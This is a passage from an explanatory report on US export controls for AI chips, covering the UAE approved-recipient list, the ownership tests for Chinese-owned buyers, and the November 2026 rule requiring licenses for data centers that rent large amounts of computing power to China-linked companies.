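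- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

All of them can receive advanced chips without a license. The government agencies and the American companies can also receive many other controlled goods under License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an older exception for trusted partners. G42 and Core42 have permission only for the chips, and that permission expires on April 6, 2027, 270 days after it began, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

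A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide, and BIS then has five days to tell the company. That is quicker than the 62 days a license took on average in 2025, and the approval covers more than one order. BIS must then add the company's name to the regulations, which takes more time.

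Under AIA, BIS described a class of trusted buyers, and each seller decided whether a customer belonged to it. Now a seller to G42 only has to find the company's name on the list. But a new company in Abu Dhabi must first persuade the US government to name it, whereas a new Dutch company could have bought chips under AIA the day it opened.

The UAE list is also stricter with American companies than the five-country exclusion. Any company headquartered in the United States can use the exclusion in Malaysia, but in Abu Dhabi, an American developer that is not among the eight, such as Anthropic, has to apply for a place on the list or use another authorization.

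For manufacturing, private companies in the UAE could already use ACM, since the country is outside D:5. Government agencies cannot use ACM, so the list gives them much broader permission. The list also allows more uses than ACM, because the listed recipients can run the chips.

### Chinese-owned buyers in allied countries

The oldest limit on sales to allied countries is still in place. A company in Germany needs a license for covered chips if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its May 2026 guidance. In the November 2026 rule, BIS describes this requirement as applying "at present" and presents the new data center control as a logical extension of it.

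Sellers therefore still have to check who owns their German and Dutch customers, even though they no longer need AIA's certificate. The test is easier to pass than AIA's was, since a German company with a Swiss or Singaporean parent, which AIA excluded, can again buy as many chips as it wants. However, BIS expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 or Macau. That could mean treating minority shareholders from those places as a warning sign, though ownership alone triggers the requirement only if the customer's ultimate parent is a Chinese company.

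Another ownership rule may soon return. In September 2025, BIS's "Affiliates Rule" extended the restrictions on certain listed organizations, such as those on the Entity List, to companies they own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. If BIS lets the suspension end, a seller will have to check for listed owners as well as the location of the ultimate parent. For example, a French joint venture might have no clear Chinese ultimate parent but still be half owned by a Chinese company on the Entity List.

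### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat the rental of computing power as an export. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them from a data center in Germany or Malaysia. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the purpose of the November 2026 rule is to close this route, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

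The new control, in section 744.24, does not require a license for the rental as such. It requires one for shipping or transferring covered chips if the party doing so knows that they will be used in a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. In H100s, that is:

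12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Suppose a German cloud company rents 500 H100s in Frankfurt to a Chinese developer. These chips total about 7,900,000 TPP, so the control does not apply. If the developer then rents 500 more at the company's site in Finland, the total is about 15,800,000 TPP. The control would then apply if the two sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the sites run separately, each is below the threshold.

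The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in Frankfurt, their combined 1,000 exceeds the threshold, but none of them comes close alone. The rule's background section refers to computing power for "an entity", while its summary refers to "companies", so a careful operator would add up all ten. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for such customers separate from the rest, and suggests that companies comment on how the total is calculated.

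The control can apply to a company long after it received its chips. If the German company bought them for European customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the company or another party making the transfer would need a license for the change. Read literally, the control would also require a supplier that knew about the rental to get a license before shipping more chips to that data center, even chips meant for a German hospital.

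Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control. The EAR's *de minimis* rules normally exclude foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but sellers and owners cannot use those rules here if they know about the prohibited use.

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, a large group of uses that includes choosing products for online shoppers and videos for social media users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat to national security. For example, a Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to recommend products to its customers. The exemption may be hard to police, since a data center operator often cannot see what a customer is running, and the same chips could train a language model.

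AIA's certificate also limited rentals, but the two limits have little in common.

| | Buyer's promise under AIA | Data center control |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers? | Any company outside Tier 1, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside it | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
| Which uses? | Training closed models in ECCN 4E091 | Any use except commercial recommender systems |
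| How much computing power? | No minimum, as long as it was for such training | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Who is responsible? | The owner that signed the certificate | Anyone who ships or transfers the chips and knows of the use, including the data center's owner or operator |

Since the change, an Indian developer can rent thousands of H100s in Spain to train the largest closed models. A provider there now needs a license to rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company, even if the company only wants to run models.

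The threshold is also much lower than the AI diffusion rule's training threshold. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year, so they would need more than ten years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that defined a 4E091 model. BIS wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and 760 H100s can serve a model to many users. The low threshold also makes it harder, though not impossible, for a Chinese company to do a large cluster's worth of training by splitting it among several unconnected providers.

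BIS will review these license applications case by case. Sales of the chips themselves to Chinese-owned companies face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get approval to rent H100s in Germany than to buy them there.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Because they must have the license by then, an operator would need to apply by December 17 if the application takes 62 days, the 2025 average, and many take longer. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable", and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators a good argument that renting out computing power was lawful at the time.

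### Comments and bills in Congress

The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it is in force but BIS can revise it after public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS asked for comments on the rule's "revisions and additions", which clearly include the five-country requirement and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A company that wants ACM to cover repairs may have to present this as a consequence of the new requirement for Malaysia, because keeping an existing exception is neither a revision nor an addition.

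Several bills in Congress would also affect these shipments. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. BIS could then regulate chip rentals directly, rather than through the transfer of chips as it does in section 744.24. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification. BIS could then learn, without relying on the distributor, that a server had left a warehouse in Singapore, which neither AIA's certificate nor ACM's records could make possible. The Meeks–Issa bill on licensing delays is more relevant now that non-American buyers in five more countries need licenses. Any of these bills that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.
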